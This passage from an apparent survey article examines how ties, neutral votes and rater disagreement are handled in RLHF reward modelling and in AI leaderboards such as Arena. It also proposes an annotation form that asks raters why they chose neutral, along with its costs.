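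Its spread was more useful for flagging decisions the model might get wrong. When the model could skip the 30% of decisions it was least sure about, its accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark, though skipping works only if somebody else can make those decisions.

### Finer scales and fewer raters

A fine rating scale can reveal disagreement that a yes-or-no question hides. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund et al., 2025) gives the example of two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that each have 60% approval. If people had more options, their ratings might cluster at the extremes on abortion and near the middle on traffic.

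They also studied how to combine finer ratings. Thirty-nine people in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers tried to predict the answers of 19 of them from those of up to 20 others, either by averaging (with a small adjustment towards the usual pattern) or by training a small neural network. On a five-point version of the scale, the network needed about 10 people to match averaging over 18, or 44% fewer. On a yes-or-no version, it needed 17.

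Ratings on a finer scale show how each person uses the scale. If someone who is usually harsh gives a policy a mild −1, other people probably like it. Averaging misses this because it ignores who gave which score. The yes-or-no version replaced every neutral answer with a coin flip, so the neutral answers lost all their meaning.

When RLHF developers reduce graded comparisons to a choice of A or B, they discard detail that would help them combine ratings better. Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that a trained network would reduce the total number of ratings needed for 10,000 items from 200,000 (20 per item) to 160,000. This estimate assumes that the same people rate every item, which is rare in practice, and that judgements of chatbot answers behave like attitudes to politics at family dinners.

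### Giving raters different weights

Instead of learning how each rater uses the scale, a developer can learn how reliable each rater is. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, keep one score per answer for everyone but multiply the score difference by a number s, which depends on the rater:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(r_A − r_B)))

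If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, a rater with rationality s = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and one with s = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. A rater with s = 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative s tends to choose the lower-scoring answer. The model estimates s from information about the rater, which may include age or gender. Estimating s this way is risky when raters disagree as a matter of taste. If older raters prefer formal answers and most raters don't, the model can fit the difference only by treating older raters as less rational.

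Huang and colleagues use a similar idea without information about the raters' backgrounds. Their method assumes each pair has one true label (A, B or tie) and estimates how often each rater gives each label for each true label. It alternates between estimating the true labels from the raters' reliability and updating that reliability from the estimated labels, until neither changes much. It then drops the pairs whose estimated label is a tie and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree on them. If the raters are equally reliable, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and one with a 3-to-1 vote gets 0.59.

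The share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%, so many pairs that had a winner under voting became ties under the method. Huang and colleagues trained two language models in three ways on both datasets, with and without the method, and scored each on three measures. The method improved 32 of the 36 results, though many gains were small. For example, one model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. MultiPref also records how confident raters were, and dropping the least confident judgements helped less (45.2%).

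The gains may not have come from knowing which raters were reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its roughly 1,000 raters, so the method treated everyone who gave the first rating of an answer as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. It worked there too. Dropping close calls and giving split votes less weight may explain much of the gains. LLM judges also decided the winners on these benchmarks, so the results can't show whether the trained models serve people whose votes got less weight.

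### Whether to keep disagreement or resolve it

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues for keeping disagreement between raters, both because it improves models and because AI systems should respect the variety of human values for its own sake. The paper accepts that raters make mistakes, such as misreading the instructions, and says that better training and clearer forms should reduce these. It also calls on developers to publish each rater's labels, as those of HelpSteer2 eventually did, so that others can study why raters differ.

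The case for resolving disagreement between raters is strongest when an answer can be wrong. Suppose the original ibuprofen reply received ratings of 1, 5, 1 and 5. Two pharmacists gave it a 1 because the drugs may be dangerous together, and two other raters gave it a 5 because it is kind and they don't know about the danger. A reward model that represents these as two equally valid views would treat a lack of knowledge as a difference in values.

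But methods that infer raters' reliability from agreement could make this worse. If three lay raters prefer the kind reply and one pharmacist prefers the blunt one, the method will probably treat the kind reply as better and give the pharmacist's ratings less weight. The pharmacist might regain that weight on other questions, but not if most questions are medical and most raters are lay people.

Removing only the bad raters is not easy either, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied gradually from rater to rater, with no separate group of unreliable people. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that working conditions shift the judgements of otherwise reliable raters. Two people with the same values could then disagree because one of them was tired.

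Experiments comparing majority labels with full votes have had mixed results. In Fang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, a Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored higher with majority labels (75.9% against 71.7%), while one trained on HelpSteer3 scored higher with full votes (79.4% against 77.7%). Such benchmarks score a model on whether it picks the answer marked as better, so predicting that people would disagree does little to raise its score.

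A developer can also use the spread in ratings without deciding who is right, by lowering an answer's score when raters disagree. Wang and colleagues subtract 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the reply that everyone rated 3 would keep its score, and the one with ratings of 1, 5, 1 and 5 would fall to 2.2. The gains in their tests were tiny, at most 0.4 points, but Siththaranjan and colleagues' results on jailbreaks suggest that a stronger penalty can help when the low ratings are warnings. Such caution is a sensible default for medical advice, but where raters differ in taste, as with the bean recipes or a poem, it would teach the model to write answers that nobody dislikes rather than ones that some people love.

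## Neutral votes in the evaluation of AI systems

On a leaderboard such as Arena's, a neutral vote affects a model's ranking instead of its training. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast before the site reveals the two models' names count towards the ranking, and that a Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into ratings. The ratings use the scale of Elo, a system for ranking chess players:

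P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

Elo's own method updates the ratings after every vote. Model A's rating changes by K × (y − P), where P is A's chance of winning according to the formula, K sets the size of the steps, and y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A is rated 1100 and B 1000, and K is 10, a draw moves 1.4 points from A to B, because the formula put A's chance of winning at 0.64 and a draw counts as only 0.5.

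Arena fits its ratings to all the votes together, but neutral votes still bring two models' ratings closer together. Stoica and colleagues describe the usual method, which counts each neutral vote as half a win and half a loss. Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and 40 prefer A, 20 prefer B and 40 are neutral. Counting the neutral votes as halves gives A 60 wins to 40, a 70-point lead. Leaving them out gives A 40 wins to 20, a 120-point lead.

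### The neutral options that voters see

Since 29 April 2023, Arena's voters have been able to call two answers a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that ties made up 18.7% and "both are bad" 17.0% of 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, or over a third together. Stoica and colleagues report that over a third of Arena's votes are ties, but only 20.4% are ties in the set they analyse. The larger figure probably includes "both are bad" votes, and the smaller one roughly matches the share of ties once those votes are removed.

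Arena, until recently called LMArena, tries to keep Ruth and Hamid, two of the five raters who gave the ibuprofen reply a 3, out of its count. Under its old name, the site told visitors that they need not vote if they were unsure which answer was better. A missing vote does less harm than a tie from someone who can't judge, but it leaves the votes on hard questions to people who are sure of themselves, rightly or wrongly. Odile, Piotr and Joan would all press the tie button. Hamid might too, although according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 2025 the site has removed votes from people whose voting patterns suggest that they vote arbitrarily.

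Arena has also started collecting votes with no usable neutral option. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with one chosen model into comparisons between two random models. Visitors can skip these comparisons, but Arena discards the skips, so only votes for A or B count. These votes have fed the leaderboards since May. Arena found that they favoured the answer on the left and added a correction to its formula. This bias would be expected if some visitors with no preference clicked the first button they saw, though Arena doesn't give a cause. For the ordinary comparisons, Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a help page updated in November, tells people to vote for the response they prefer and doesn't mention neutral votes.

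Other sites have made different choices. TTS Arena, which ranks synthetic voices, makes listeners pick one of two recordings and allows no skips. An evaluation tool from NVIDIA has five grades from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with a tie in the middle, and separate options for "both bad" and for skipping, so Ruth's and Joan's votes would be recorded differently. Judge Arena, a site that compares LLM judges, has a tie but no "both bad". A user called ChuckMcSneed asked for one in *Add "both bad" option*. A member of the team behind the site replied that A, B and tie already cover every case, and that "both bad" would invite "both good" and "both mediocre". That is true of the ranking, which depends only on which answer is better. But another user had complained that voters could not penalise two judges that both gave high marks to a poor answer.

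### How a "both are bad" vote counts

Arena records ties and "both are bad" votes separately, but its early ranking code, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Human level representation?*, scored both as 0.5. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the code behind the more recent leaderboards, does not state how that code scores them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu count each as half a win when they compute their own ratings from Arena's data, whereas Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a copy of a later set of Arena votes, codes a tie as 0.5 and a "both are bad" vote as 0, the same as a loss.

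If a vote rejecting both answers counts as half a win for each model, a weak model gains points when its answer is rejected along with a strong model's. In the forum thread, one user suggested counting the vote as a win for human intelligence over both models. Human intelligence would then play the same role as the imaginary, barely acceptable answer described earlier for reward models, and a leaderboard could show whether the models were any good as well as which was better.

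The two kinds of neutral vote also show different trends over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied pairs of models that had not changed, such as dated versions that a company promises not to update. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. On 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People who picked a winner were as likely as before to pick the stronger model, which won about two-thirds of such votes throughout 2024.

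A shift to harder questions is unlikely to fully explain the rise, because the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question prompts in English. It rose for individual voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The researchers think that better models raised people's standards, but they accept that voters may instead have become better at spotting flaws, and it is impossible to tell which from the votes.

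Whatever the cause, this change alters the ratings when neutral votes count as half-wins. In the example above, A led B by 70 points with 40 neutral votes in 100. If 8 more of the 100 voters rejected both answers and the remaining 52 still preferred A by two to one, the lead would shrink to 61 points, although neither the models nor anyone's preference between them had changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu removed most of the drift in "both are bad" votes by measuring it on other unchanged models and subtracting it, which cut the average rise per model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

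### What a draw says about the two models

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a draw shows that two models are equally good. They used three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chats, 24,000 on models that search the web, and 30,000 on models that answer questions about images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each set, so the researchers probably counted "both are bad" votes as draws.

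The researchers went through the votes in order. Before each vote, they used the current ratings to predict a win for A, a win for B or a draw, choosing a draw when the two models' chances were close. They then updated the ratings with the actual result. They did this with four rating systems, first updating after every vote and then only after votes that weren't draws. In both versions, they still had to predict the draws.

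Ignoring draws improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset. The average gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for an online version of Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 (a chess system that tracks how uncertain each rating is) and 0.5% for TrueSkill (Microsoft's system for matching video game players). Dropping the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from making fewer updates.

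These are relative gains on a low base. On the web-search votes, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%, while always guessing a draw would have been right 30% to 40% of the time. When a draw was not an allowed prediction, its accuracy at picking the winner rose from 64.6% to 65.1%. This second accuracy depends only on which of the two models has the higher rating, so counting draws put only a few models in the wrong order. The systems in this test also adjust ratings one vote at a time, so a run of uninformative draws can make a rating less accurate. Arena fits all the votes together, so its ratings should be less affected.

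To find out what draws reflect, the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 text chats for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. If other prompts led to a draw 35% of the time, the easiest ones would do so about 48% of the time. Both models usually answer a very easy question well, and they often give the same answer to a factual one. The extra draws are presumably ordinary ties, because Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that "both are bad" votes were slightly rarer than average on easy prompts.

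Voters called a tie about as often between closely rated models as between more distant ones, except in the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps, where ties were 4% to 11% less likely. The Rao–Kupper formula, in which a voter calls a tie when the difference is too small to notice, also predicts a weak link at gaps of this size, so this result is little evidence against it. If equally rated models tie a third of the time, the formula predicts that a gap of 100 points lowers the tie rate only from 33.3% to 31.0%, or by 7%. The study that found more ties between evenly matched models on Arena may therefore also be right, since the effect can be small but consistent.

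### Predicting draws

Stoica and colleagues instead aimed to describe all the votes on Arena, including draws, as accurately as possible. They analysed 1,374,996 votes on 129 models. When every pair of models shared a single threshold, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson formulas had an error of more than 10% on ties. The researchers therefore gave each pair its own threshold η, the sum of a contribution from each model, to account for models that draw more often than their ratings suggest. This reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

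The improvement is less impressive than it sounds. The version used in the main comparison has 20 tie parameters for each model, or 2,580 in all, to describe 3,455 pairs. A formula with that many parameters will match the votes used to fit it very closely, whether or not it captures the reason for the draws. The highest-ranked models also kept stable positions on the leaderboard under every formula compared, while lower-ranked models moved more.

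Voters are more often neutral when the two models are similar. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that voters were neutral in 44% of comparisons between two versions of the same model and 43% of those between different sizes of it, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Answers with similar wording also drew more neutral votes. When voters did choose between related models, they agreed on the winner more than the ratings implied. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Similar answers probably leave more voters without a preference, and make the remaining difference easier to see for the rest.

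A draw between related models is weak evidence that they are equally good. Bakshi and colleagues added six parameters to the ordinary rating formula to account for how often related models draw and how one-sided the votes between them are otherwise. This improved predictions of new votes by about a thousandth, and the parameters for draws accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The largest change to any model's rating was 8 points, and no model moved more than three places in the ranking.

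The two studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Tang and colleagues found that a draw is weak evidence of the models' strength, and Stoica and colleagues found that strength alone is not enough to predict a draw. Both results follow if some pairs draw more often for reasons unrelated to strength. Those draws bring the models' ratings closer together. Setting a threshold for each pair reduces this effect, and ignoring draws eliminates it.

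Rao and Kupper's formula and Davidson's give different answers for the same votes. With 40 votes for A, 20 for B and 40 draws, Rao and Kupper's formula with a separate threshold for the pair gives a gap of 85 points, between the 70 points from counting draws as half a win and the 120 from ignoring them. Davidson's formula with a separate constant for the pair gives 120 whatever the number of draws. A threshold for each pair also cannot represent the main finding of Tang and colleagues, because the same two models meet on both easy and hard prompts. They suggest that ratings should take the prompt into account, which would address this, but they did not build such a system. A developer who only wants to know which model is better can reasonably ignore draws, but knowing how often users will notice the difference requires modeling them.

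### Testing reward models on equally good answers

On a leaderboard, nobody knows whether two answers were equally good. A benchmark can avoid this problem by using questions with several correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2025), the test of reward models that ResponseRank's developers used, has a set of prompts called Ties for this purpose. A prompt might ask for any city in France, so "Lyon" and "Lille" are equally good and "Turin" is wrong.

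The score has two parts. The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the smallest gap between a correct and a wrong answer must be larger than the gap between the best-scored and worst-scored correct answers. If a model gives the correct answers Lyon and Lille 3.0 and 2.6 and the wrong answer Turin 1.0, the gaps are 1.6 and 0.4, so it passes both parts. If the scores are 5.0, 2.0 and 1.0, it passes the first part but fails the second, because Lyon is 3.0 above Lille and Lille is only 1.0 above Turin. Training a chatbot on those scores would mostly teach it to say Lyon. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this, since it only checks whether a correct answer scores highest.

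The Ties set has only 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, but the final score is a plain average over six subjects, so one Ties prompt counts for about three and a half times as much as a typical prompt from the others. Some researchers leave the set out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) did so because its evaluation requires each prompt to have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so its results can't show whether the methods it tests favor some equally good answers over others. The Ties set also covers only one kind of neutrality, in which the answers are equal because both are correct. Joan would call that a tie, but a reward model could pass every prompt and still handle Piotr's mixed feelings badly.

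Developers who replace voters with LLM judges have to check how often the judges call ties, as well as whether they pick winners where people are divided. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 13,952 pairs of arguments. People called a tie in 14% to 18% of cases, depending on which quality they were judging. Mistral-7B, a small model, did so in up to 92% of cases when instructed to reason first. Giving the small and medium models worked examples fixed the excess of ties but made them favour one position in the pair, and in one test the judge chose the second argument 95% of the time. Larger models called fewer ties. An LLM judge's tie rate may therefore depend more on the judge and its instructions than on the answers.

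### How few votes can change the order

Leaderboards separate the best models by small margins, so a few votes can matter. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a fast way to find the votes whose removal would change a ranking most. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. The method looks for the most influential votes, so removing the same number at random would almost never have this effect.

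The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller test, was notably more robust, which the researchers think is because it used expert raters and carefully written prompts. Overall, rankings based on LLM judges were about as fragile as those based on human judges.

LMArena handles close results by reporting a rank spread for each model alongside its raw rank, which is its position by rating. The best rank in the spread is one more than the number of other models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. In LMArena's example, four models had a spread that included first place. The raw ranks alone do not show that the votes fail to separate these models.

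The intervals measure the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of votes. They do not cover the choice of how to score neutral votes, which can also change the models' ranking. Suppose models A and B have each been compared 100 times with a third model, C, and with no other model.

| | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Score if neutral votes are halves | Score if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
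| A against C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% | 67% |
| B against C | 58 | 32 | 10 | 63% | 64% |

B ranks higher if neutral votes count as half a win, and A ranks higher if they are left out. More votes in the same proportions would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which order is right. That depends on why people were neutral about A so often. If A mostly met C on easy questions, the draws are weak evidence about A's quality, and A probably deserves the higher rank. If voters compared A and C carefully on hard questions and found them equally good, the draws are evidence that A is close to C, and B probably deserves the higher rank.

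## Designing an annotation protocol

Nobody can tell from a finished set of votes why raters were neutral, but a developer who is still collecting ratings can ask them. How the developer should use their reasons depends on the raters' role, so the developer has to decide this role before designing the form.

### What raters are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or public opinion. Or they may hold authority, so that their verdict gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken, much as a small legislature's vote would.

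Coyne finds all three in published work. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and it counted against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's early work comes closer to treating ratings as evidence, because the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Jury learning, a 2022 method for training classifiers, gives groups of people authority, because the developer chooses which groups settle a question and in what proportions.

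Coyne mainly discusses how to choose raters, word their instructions and combine their verdicts, but the roles also imply different ways to handle a neutral answer.

| Role of the raters | "I can't tell which is better" | "Each is better in a way that matters" |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | The guidelines have a gap, so ask the designers | The designers decide which quality counts for more |
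| Evidence about a fact | This rater has supplied no evidence, so ask someone who knows | The question covers several facts, so split it |
| Evidence about public opinion | Count the rater among the people who have no view | Count the rater among the people who are torn |
| Authority | Record an abstention, and don't let an expert overrule it | Treat both answers as acceptable |

A developer can safely drop Ruth's neutral answer if her role was to supply evidence about drugs, but not if it was to represent the public, because then the share of people without a view is part of what the developer wants to know.

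The ibuprofen reply involves two of these roles. Coyne treats the accuracy of a medication dose as a question of fact, and tone as mainly a matter for the designers, who have a stake in how their product sounds. Piotr's 1 for the advice is therefore evidence, though weak evidence unless he knows some pharmacology, and his 5 for the tone is a judgement on the designers' behalf. Coyne recommends collecting judgements of such qualities separately, with different raters and instructions for each. Piotr would then not have to weigh tone against advice, but somebody still would. Coyne leaves this open, saying only that the developer must again choose between designers, evidence and an authoritative panel.

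Raters also need to know which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but their instructions didn't specify by whose standard. One rater may apply what she thinks is company policy while another applies his own values, and Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree. Clearer wording can fix much of this problem. A protocol can use "Which best fits company policy?" to elicit the designers' view and "Given what you know, is this true?" to elicit the rater's evidence.

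### Scoring and comparing the same answers

The developer also has to choose between pointwise ratings and pairwise comparisons, and the choice affects neutral judgments more than any others. Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both for 500 pairs of answers from a small language model in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Thirteen raters scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs and could call them equal. The winner or tie implied by the scores differed from the comparison result for 59% of the pairs.

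| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 27.5% |
| Scores: a winner | 17.5% | 41.5% |

Scores and comparisons gave opposite winners in only 14.2% of the pairs. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Equal scores also barely predicted ties in the comparisons. Raters called the answers equal in 33% of the pairs with equal scores and in 30% of the pairs with different ones.

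Some of the conflict between scores and comparisons arises because different people did the scoring and the comparing. Even within the comparison format, one rater matched the majority of three others only about 63% of the time, counting half a match when only the rater or only the majority said "equal".

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed that problem by giving the same people both tasks. Thirty-three graduate students scored and compared answers to 720 prompts from an Anthropic dataset, at different times and in a different order. A student's comparison matched the winner or tie implied by their own scores in 60% of cases. In about 28% only one of the two was neutral, and in 12% they named opposite winners. Students therefore agreed with themselves across formats hardly more often than two different students agreed when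 comparing the same pair (59%). The gap is somewhat wider (0.50 against 0.40) on a measure that corrects for chance and counts a mismatch between neutral and a winner as a smaller disagreement than opposite winners.

The researchers asked whether disagreement comes from the items, the raters or the task. They called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three steps apart, which happened for about 10% of scores and 13% of comparisons. If some prompts were hard to judge, the same ones should have been ambiguous in both scoring and comparison, but the overlap was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. They conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. That may be too strong, because with two raters per item, a single slip can make an easy item look ambiguous, and the overlap would be low even between two rounds of the same task. Chance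 alone would give an overlap of only 0.10 to 0.15, so some prompts are probably harder than others.

Scores and comparisons agree much more closely when the developer averages over several people. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores for one dataset correlated at 0.85 with scores computed from other people's comparisons. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 in HelpSteer2 between the average preference and the difference in helpfulness scores, though their raters scored both answers just before comparing them, which must have raised the correlation. The two formats evidently put clearly good and clearly bad answers in the same order and differ on close calls, where raters are neutral.

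Format also matters when the developer tests the finished system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. The 0.7-point difference under scoring is too small to mean much, but the 5.9-point difference under comparison shows how a developer who trains and tests with comparisons could overstate an improvement.

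HelpSteer2's scores and comparisons trained about equally accurate reward models, so neither format is clearly better. However, Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that preferences derived from score differences made poor training data, so it makes sense to collect judgements in the form the training will use. Developers can also collect both. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each answer alone for safety, factual grounding and format, then compare the answers for overall preference. The scores show when both answers in a pair are unacceptable.

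### Order, layout and instructions

Small changes to a form, such as the order of its questions, can shift answers by several percentage points. In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, some raters labeled all their tweets for hate speech and then for offensive language, while others did the reverse. Raters applied each label less often when it came second. The share of tweets marked as hate speech fell from 33.5% to 31.8%, and the share marked as offensive fell from 59.0% to 54.4%. The researchers suspect fatigue. An earlier experiment they describe found a larger drop for hate speech, from 46.6% to 39.3%, but almost no change for offensive language. A form that always asks for good points before bad ones would therefore probably collect too few bad points.

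Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that the previous item influences the next judgement, sometimes pulling it closer and sometimes pushing it away. For example, a dull reply may get a 4 if it follows a dreadful one. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter recommend showing items in random order, so that one sequence doesn't influence every annotator in the same way, though this doesn't remove the effects. The left and right positions of paired answers need shuffling too. HelpSteer2's raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and Wang and colleagues can't tell whether position caused this or stronger models more often wrote the second answer.

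Instructions affect ties especially strongly. The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) ask raters to use the tie option "very, very rarely", for answers that are indistinguishable or equally poor. That gives Piotr and Ruth no suitable option, since they can see plainly that the two replies differ. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), raters compared tutoring by people and by a language model on four qualities, and were told to choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five of its 35 raters chose it 5 times in 600 judgements. Raters who weren't given such a warning called 20% of the pairs equal in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment and 31% in Bansal and colleagues'. The tasks differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap of that size.

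Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior". Raters could decline to choose only by marking "neither response is valid" for pairs too bad to compare. Ties still appeared when the researchers averaged the ratings. If two raters find A slightly better and one finds B slightly better, for example, the average rounds to zero. The researchers dropped the 22% of pairs that rounded to zero as low-confidence data, which discarded the choices raters had made on them.

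Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report that respondents tend to skip instructions and rarely click on definitions, especially when they think they already understand the term, so the button itself should say what "tie" means. They suggest writing at an eighth-grade reading level or below. They also warn that raters lean on examples, so guidelines that illustrate ties only with two identical recipes would lead raters to treat nothing else as a tie. According to DeCastellarnau, asking people how good something is gives better data than asking whether they agree that it is good. Setting options apart visually also affects the answers, so "I can't tell" should be visually separate from the scale.

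More detailed instructions can increase agreement but make ratings less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to get coders to agree on how violent television programmes were. The researchers defined violence so exactly that the coders agreed, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions and a small pilot in which the developer checks whether each disagreement would disappear with a clearer task or comes from the raters' own values.

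LLM judges seem more sensitive to task design than people are. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. When a model repeated a design, its median agreement with itself was 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed. The share of tweets that the models marked as offensive or hateful typically varied by 5.6 to 5.7 percentage points between designs, compared with 2.7 to 3.3 for people. This comparison is rough because the models and the people weren't given the same set of designs.

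They also found that asking the models how confident they were raised the share of tweets the models marked as offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share marked as hate speech by 1.0 point. A follow-up question can change the answer it is supposed to explain, so developers should check whether this also happens with human annotators.

### A form that asks why

The following protocol puts these pieces together for pairwise comparisons.

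1. Ask which answer is better, with the options "A", "B" and "neither is better". Put the two answers in random order, and state in the question whose standard applies.
2. If the rater chooses "neither", ask why on the next screen: "they are about equal", "each is better in a way that matters" or "I can't tell which is better".
3. If each is better in some way, ask how good the good points of each answer are and how bad its bad points are, from 1 to 5. Vary which question comes first.
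4. Show 5% of the pairs to the same rater again, after at least 20 other items and with the sides swapped.
5. Show those same pairs to several other raters.
6. Store every answer with a code for the rater, the time spent on each screen, the order of the items and the version of the form.

Annotators give their reason for a neutral rating on a second screen because most people who chose the midpoint in the British survey admitted they had no opinion only when the interviewer asked why.

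Suppose the five raters compare the kind ibuprofen reply with the blunt one and all choose "neither". Joan and Odile say the replies are about equal, so the form doesn't distinguish Joan from Odile. Piotr says each reply is better in a way that matters, and gives the kind one 5 for its good points and 5 for its bad ones. Ruth says she can't tell. Hamid presses whichever button is nearest, so the reason he gives is meaningless, and only his response time or his answers to repeated pairs could reveal this.

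A lay reader who wrongly trusts the kind reply will choose it and never see the follow-up. For medical, legal and technical prompts, an expert should therefore check a sample of the comparisons where raters chose a winner, as well as the neutral ones. The developer can also make such mistakes less likely by giving raters reference material. The raters in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* see reference notes beside the answers. They also see the AI system's own analysis of what the user wanted. This is riskier, since labellers who see a suggested label tend to trust it too much, according to Eckman, Plank and Kreuter.

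Raters may also learn to avoid the follow-up. Survey researchers use the term motivated misreporting for what happens when people work out that "yes" leads to more questions and start answering "no". Raters paid by the item would soon notice that calling a tie takes 15 seconds longer than picking a winner, and would start inventing winners. Paying by the hour reduces the temptation, as does asking everyone who picks a winner how much better it is, which takes about as long as the tie follow-up. A pilot can measure the problem by giving a random half of the raters the form without the follow-up. If they call many more ties, the follow-up is discouraging raters from calling ties.

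### What it costs

Suppose a developer wants judgements of 10,000 pairs, each of which takes a minute, and raters are neutral about 30% of them. The follow-up for neutral pairs takes 15 seconds on average, which allows 7 seconds for the reason and, for the one in five that is mixed, another 40 seconds for the good and bad ratings.

| | Extra minutes | Added to the basic 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
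| Follow-up on 3,000 neutral answers | 750 | 7.5% |
| 500 repeated pairs | 500 | 5.0% |
| **Total** | **1,250** | **12.5%** |

The total leaves out the follow-ups on repeated pairs, which would add less than half a percentage point. It also leaves out the additional raters and the experts, who cost more than everything in the table. Showing the 500 repeated pairs to four more people adds 2,000 minutes, or 20%. If raters can't judge 900 of the neutral pairs and a pharmacist spends three minutes on each, that adds 2,700 minutes at a pharmacist's rate. Asking every rater who picks a winner how much better it is would add 1,750 minutes.

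A developer on a small budget could therefore run the follow-up and the repeats on everything, and send experts only the topics where "I can't tell" is most common. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a study in which labellers marked "uncertain" more often on some kinds of text, and the model trained on their labels performed poorly on the same kinds.

Asking raters why they chose neutral probably won't make a reward model much more accurate on ordinary pairs. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback methods, includes an analysis of HelpSteer3 in which a plain choice between two responses carried most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference. Scores and written comments added only modestly to it, which is unsurprising, since the choice is the closest of the three to that preference. The better argument for the follow-up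 is that discarding the neutral ratings would waste 3,000 minutes of work, and with 750 more minutes the developer would learn which of them can be used and which need an expert.

### What to do with each answer

The table gives a rule for each outcome, assuming that the raters' role is to supply evidence or to extend the designers' judgement. Some rules are based on experiments in AI training, and others only on research with survey respondents or psychology participants.

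| Outcome | What the developer does | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are equal | Train on the pair as a tie | AI training experiments, mostly with small gains |
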